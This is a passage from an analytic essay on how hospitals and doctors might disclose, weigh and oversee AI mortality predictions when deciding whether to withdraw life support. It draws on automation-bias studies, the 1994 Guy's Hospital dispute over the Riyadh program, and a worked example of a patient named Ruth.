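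The answer also changes if the doctor uses the prediction in the conversation. A patient who is deciding on a do-not-resuscitate order because a doctor said "you may have less than a year" is relying on the prediction and should be able to ask where it came from.

When doctors cite a prediction in proposing to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, the potential harm from an error and the family's ability to act on the information are both at their highest. An error could kill the patient, and the family can ask for more tests, a second opinion or a time-limited trial, or decide without the model. The framework therefore favors asking for consent.

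The model may have produced its forecast before anyone speaks to the family, so their consent may apply only to hearing it. The doctor can ask whether they want to hear the forecast and leave it out of the discussion if they do not. Refusing to hear it should not affect the patient's care.

Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, lists what a hospital should disclose:

1. that it is using an AI tool
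2. what the tool does
3. roughly how it works, including the clinician's part
4. why the hospital believes it improves care
5. how the hospital checks its performance, including in different groups of patients
6. any choice the patient has about its use

The list describes the tool in general, so a family facing the withdrawal of treatment would also need information about the patient. In less than a minute, a doctor could explain the tool, the prediction and its reliability by saying, "A computer program estimates that your husband has about a 3% chance of waking. It learned partly from patients whose treatment was stopped early, so it could be too pessimistic. I'll tell you what his own tests show and how sure I am."

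### Objections to the framework

The commentary from Stanford Law School makes three criticisms of the framework. It relies on staff to catch a tool's errors, although Mello and colleagues admit that busy people tend to defer to computers. It depends on patients acting on what they learn, yet describes them as overloaded. And it leaves hospitals to assess risk when they may not be able to. In a 2025 survey, only 8% of health care organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. A hospital that cannot measure the risk has an incentive to call it low, because then it does not have to tell anyone.

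The first criticism is especially serious for decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, because doctors rarely see the errors they would need to learn from. A hospital should not use its doctors' oversight of the algorithm as a reason to tell families less.

The second argument also has merit, since the relatives in Cox's trial understood little of a forecast that was carefully explained to them. A frightened family may understand even less about training data. The commentary suggests having intermediaries evaluate such tools on patients' behalf, but acknowledges that they do not yet exist in health care. Until they do, families will depend on the hospital to have tested the model properly, whatever the doctor tells them.

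Telling people can also do harm. Patients rated AI-drafted messages as more empathetic than doctors' own, then rated them lower after learning that AI was involved. A family might dismiss an accurate forecast because it came from a computer, and the patient could then get treatment they would have refused. But a patient who could have recovered may die if the family trusts a mistaken forecast because nobody mentioned its weaknesses.

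## How much weight doctors should give a prediction

A doctor has to decide how far to trust a prediction before telling a family about it. Intensive care specialists argued publicly about this in 1994, when a London hospital was testing a computer program that picked out patients it predicted would die.

A team at a military hospital in Saudi Arabia developed the Riyadh Intensive Care Program, which Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988) describe in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*. Each day, the program takes a patient's APACHE II score, a measure of how ill they are, and adjusts it for how many organs have failed and for how long. It predicts death from the change in the adjusted score since the day before and from a fixed threshold.

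*Identification of Futility in Intensive-Care* (Atkinson, 1994, *The Lancet*) reports on a program that predicted that 137 of 3,600 patients would die. By 90 days after discharge, 131 of the 137 had died. Two of the six survivors died later, but the other four were alive with a good quality of life.

The program's specificity was 99.8%, but about one in 23 of the patients it flagged survived. With only 137 flags, the true share of flagged patients who survive could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. The program also missed more than three-quarters of the deaths.

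Earlier results had looked better. *Outcome Prediction for the Individual Patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) describes a test on 831 patients whose doctors did not see the predictions. The program predicted 109 deaths, all correctly, but a program that was wrong in 1% of such predictions would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting all 109 right. At another teaching hospital, Arnold, Clyburn and Willis (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, found three false predictions of death alongside about 31 correct ones. They suspected that a change in the hospital's antibiotic policy was the cause, which would mean that better treatment had made the program's predictions too pessimistic.

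### The dispute at Guy's Hospital

David Bihari, who ran intensive care at Guy's Hospital, said on BBC television in August 1994 that budget cuts would force him to use a computer program to help choose whose treatment to stop. The program's screen showed a coffin for any patient unlikely to survive 90 days, according to The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed*. The hospital trust replied that the program was for audit only and that Bihari had no authority to use it in decisions about care. Colleagues accused him of scaremongering to make a point about health service funding.

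Bihari replied in a letter to the newspaper, *Computers do not decide to stop life support*, that doctors and families would still make the decisions, but that ignoring the program's information would be unethical. He estimated that intensive care units were turning away perhaps one in four patients referred to them, so treating the hopelessly ill kept out people who could recover.

Coakley (1994), also a doctor, accepted in *Human side to death computer* that past patients' results could help a doctor's judgement, but not that they could replace years of experience. In a letter to The Independent, *Computerised predictions of mortality*, a consultant at Guy's Hospital thought that if computers consistently outperformed doctors, people should entrust part of the decision to them, as they do when flying.

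Bihari's point about beds had some merit. Half of the flagged patients died within two days, but others lived much longer, and the days after the prediction made up 62% of the group's 1,492 days in intensive care. Stopping treatment at each flag would have freed most of those roughly 925 days, but it would probably also have killed the four patients who went on to live well.

But Bihari was combining two reasons for stopping treatment: the patient could not benefit, and somebody else needed the bed. A family who heard that a computer had predicted death would think treatment was stopped because the patient could not benefit, even if the need for the bed had been decisive. *Ethical issues a major focus as Canada hosts intensive and critical care* (Williams, 1997) reports that René Chang, who had helped develop the program, told a conference three years later that it needed further refinement.

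### What doctors do when the advice is wrong

Bihari's assurance that doctors decide protects patients only if doctors notice the computer's mistakes, and in some experiments they mostly don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

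Intensive care doctors did much better in a simulated ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 physicians to choose drug doses for a mannequin with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each worked through six cases, two of which included unsafe advice from the AI. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a senior opinion.

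The most likely reason for the difference is that the unsafe doses were extreme enough for a doctor to see that they were absurd. A wrong mammogram category looks much like a right one, and so does a wrong forecast, because a 3% chance of recovery is believable for almost anyone who is very ill.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence about forecasts of death. Three intensive care clinicians predicted the outcomes of 72 past patients and then reviewed the predictions of an AI agent that had read about half of each patient's records. The agent ranked patients as well as the clinicians. The researchers had deliberately included many cases the agent got wrong, and its predictions of death within 90 days were wrong for 33 of the 72 patients. For 20 of those 33, at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too.

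The clinicians rated the agent's prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. The prediction was correct in only 117 reviews, so they must have given that rating in at least 65 of the 99 reviews where it was wrong. They weren't necessarily careless, because a sensible prediction can turn out wrong. But this suggests that doctors who check predictions against the same records will miss most of the errors.

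Doctors also don't reliably learn from results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 invented patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each result immediately, but still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and judged that it worked better in the first group. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise this.

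These physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label. But they got accurate feedback, which doctors who withdraw life support do not get.

### Good advice that doctors ignore

Doctors also reject advice that would have helped. In Festor and colleagues' study, physicians would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious failure than following bad advice.

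In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a chatbot. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the chatbot had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it missed most of the possible gain. Similarly, doctors in MARS-ED saw a risk score that was better than their own judgement but did not change their plans.

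Often people compromise. Researchers measure this with the "weight of advice", which is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far people move their own estimate towards the advice they receive, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average of 0.51, and participants seemed to give the advice more weight under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the person and the computer are about equally reliable, but people who do it by habit will move just as far towards bad advice.

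### Explanations and wording

Showing doctors the reasons for a prediction may not help them spot its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice they overrode barely changed, from 40.0% without explanations to 37.7% with them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

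Festor and colleagues' results suggest one reason. Half of their physicians wore working eye-tracking glasses, which showed that these physicians looked at unsafe recommendations more than safe ones. But they did not look more at the explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have judged the advice against what they already believed.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is safer to give doctors information and leave the choice to them than to tell them what to do. In the study, 228 American critical care physicians each chose fluids and blood pressure drugs for up to six difficult written cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance. The physicians saw a single recommended treatment, a few options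 to consider, or a few to avoid. Each physician got no advice on one case.

| Advice | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | Expected share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The physicians who got the bluntest version of the advice did best, even though the advice was poor. Their lead was statistically clear only over the "avoid" group, and no form of advice was clearly better or worse than none. When the recommendation was bad, many physicians chose a similar treatment instead, such as the same drug with a little more fluid, and these adjustments were often good. Some said the recommendation had made them think harder about the case. Softer wording didn't prevent over-reliance. When the program wrongly warned against a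 good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

This result may not carry over to life support, because a doctor can't partly withdraw a ventilator the way they can adjust a dose by one step. The nearest equivalent to a one-step adjustment is a time-limited trial of treatment.

### One patient and two forecasts

Suppose a 66-year-old woman, Ruth, has been on a ventilator for 12 days with pneumonia and failing kidneys. Her chance of recovering enough to go home is 3% according to a model. Her doctor thinks it is 15%, partly because she has needed less oxygen since yesterday. Ruth cannot speak for herself, but her son is sure that she would accept more weeks of treatment like this for a 10% chance of going home, but not for a lower one.

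If the model is right and treatment continues, 97 of 100 patients like Ruth will go through weeks of treatment they would have refused. If the doctor is right and treatment stops, 15 of those 100 will die when they could have gone home.

One rule is for doctors to use the prediction only as a prompt for conversation. The low figure leads the doctor to talk with Ruth's son today, and then the doctor sets it aside. The son hears 15%, and treatment continues. This rule suits the Penn alerts, which were meant to start conversations.

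For Ruth, this rule could mean ignoring the more accurate forecast. Parikh and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians overestimate the prognosis for up to 70% of their patients. *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients*, an early test of the Riyadh program, found that between 7.7% and 16.7% of the patients whom doctors and nurses expected to die survived, and that the program never predicted death for a patient who survived. The rule is also hard to follow. A doctor who starts with an estimate of 15%, sees the model's 3% and moves halfway ends up at 9%, just below what Ruth would accept, without having decided to use the model.

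Doctors should treat a prediction as one test among several. Matthew Hanna, a pathologist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, recommends using AI output as "yet another data point" (Kusterbeck, 2025, *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*). *Medical futility and its challenges*, a review, calls severity scores useful but not authoritative for an individual. A doctor also has evidence that the model may lack. Family medicine residents interviewed for *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* (Postill, Dent and colleagues, 2025) mentioned frailty and how hard a patient is working to breathe.

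The trouble is that "one test among several" can mean almost anything. Suppose 20% of patients in Ruth's condition recover.

| How the doctor combines the forecasts | Ruth's chance |
|---|---|
| Keeps 15%, having already considered everything in the model | 15% |
| Averages the two | 9% |
| Treats them as separate pieces of evidence | 2% |

The last row multiplies the odds from the two forecasts and divides by the odds for the average patient: (3/97 × 15/85) ÷ (20/80) = 0.022, or about a 2% chance. The result is lower than either forecast because both are worse than average and the method treats them as independent evidence. But the doctor and the model probably both used the same blood tests, in which case the method counts the same evidence twice. Combining forecasts slightly improved accuracy in SUPPORT, which is some evidence for the method. Without an agreed method, though, doctors can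 choose one that puts the result on whichever side of 10% they already preferred.

**Doctors should treat the prediction as a second opinion and review any serious disagreement.** Ruth would accept the odds in one forecast but not the other, so the hospital asks another intensive care doctor for an estimate without revealing either figure. Somebody also checks the model's inputs, and may find that they date from before her oxygen needs fell. Treatment continues in the meantime.

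The early Riyadh test is somewhat encouraging. No patient survived when the staff and the program both predicted death, although these joint predictions covered only 20% of deaths. But nobody reviews the cases where doctor and model agree, and both can be wrong, as the clinicians and the AI agent were in 20 of 33 cases. If Ruth's doctor had also estimated 3%, nobody would have reviewed her case.

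Hospitals would also need to decide what the review can settle. In Kusterbeck's article, Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University asks whether an AI system should break the tie when two doctors disagree. The system's agreement with one doctor should count for little if both learned from the same hospital's past decisions.

**Doctors should require more evidence before letting a pessimistic prediction limit treatment than before letting an optimistic one extend it.** The 3% forecast therefore cannot justify stopping Ruth's treatment until something independent supports it, such as several more days without improvement. The model would also need a good record among patients whose treatment had continued. If instead the model had given 15% and the doctor 3%, the model's forecast would be enough to justify those extra days. The standards differ because a mistaken forecast can be exposed only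 if treatment continues. The European guidelines on cardiac arrest show similar caution by requiring a wait and at least two bad signs.

However, continuing treatment can also do harm. Bihari wrote of the "tremendous suffering and indignity" of dying in intensive care, and other patients may need the bed. Five more days for 100 patients like Ruth would take up to 500 days of intensive care. That is about 33 days for each patient who could recover if the doctor's estimate of 15% is right, and 167 if the model's 3% is right. The rule therefore needs a date for reconsidering treatment, and it should never override a refusal. If Ruth would have refused treatment even with a 15% chance of recovery, her doctors don't need better evidence about whether the model's estimate is right.

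Continuing Ruth's treatment for a few more days, with a review during that time, looks like the best choice. If the model is right, she will have a few more bad days, but if the doctor is right, she could die because treatment was stopped now.

None of these rules shows whether the doctor or the model forecasts better when they disagree. The model's overall AUROC doesn't show this either, because the two may agree about most of the patients used to calculate it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the AI turned right answers into wrong ones and the reverse. A hospital could do this for forecasts of death, but the test would be fair only for patients whose treatment continued.

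### What the rules on oversight require

Regulators mostly require that a person be able to overrule a model, but do not specify how much weight that person should give it. According to Vinas and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act bars AI from operating autonomously in high-risk fields such as health care, and people are expected to validate or reject its output. More exactly, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily) and override the result. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices only from August 2027.

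In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates some decision support software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A points score that a doctor can add up on paper should easily meet this condition, but a model with thousands of inputs may not.

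The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. That principle is consistent with all four rules for Ruth, so it would not help her doctor choose between 3% and 15%.

Making doctors responsible for the decision can even encourage them to defer to the prediction. In a hypothetical case that Collins and colleagues wrote for hospital ethicists, a doctor disagrees with an AI warning that a patient is at high risk of suicide. Hospital policy leaves the decision to the doctor, who worries about being sued for ignoring the warning. A doctor who continues treatment despite a prediction of death may have a similar worry, and agreeing with the computer is easier to defend.

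### Whether a sign-off changes decisions

None of these experiments compared a required sign-off with no sign-off, so they offer only indirect evidence that approval alone is a weak safeguard. Doctors cancelled only about one in ten default referrals to palliative care. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, so how well sign-off works depends a good deal on who signs and what they know.

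Requiring doctors to sign off on recommendations can also block good advice. Suppose one in 20 recommendations is unsafe, and doctors stop safe and unsafe ones at the rates in Festor and colleagues' simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Sign-off does more good than harm if the unsafe advice could kill and the safe advice makes little difference, but not if blocking a safe recommendation is as harmful as following an unsafe one.

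Some kinds of sign-off probably work better than others. In experiments with invented tissue samples, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. A hospital could also require doctors to write down their own estimate and reasons before they see the model's prediction, which would make any later change visible.

Doctors who make their own judgment before seeing a prediction may then ignore it, as may have happened in MARS-ED, where they saw the score only after making a plan. If the prediction is meant to remind doctors to talk with a patient, ignoring it would defeat its purpose, so they should see it first. For a decision about life support, it is worth having doctors make their own estimate first, even if some accurate predictions then have less influence.
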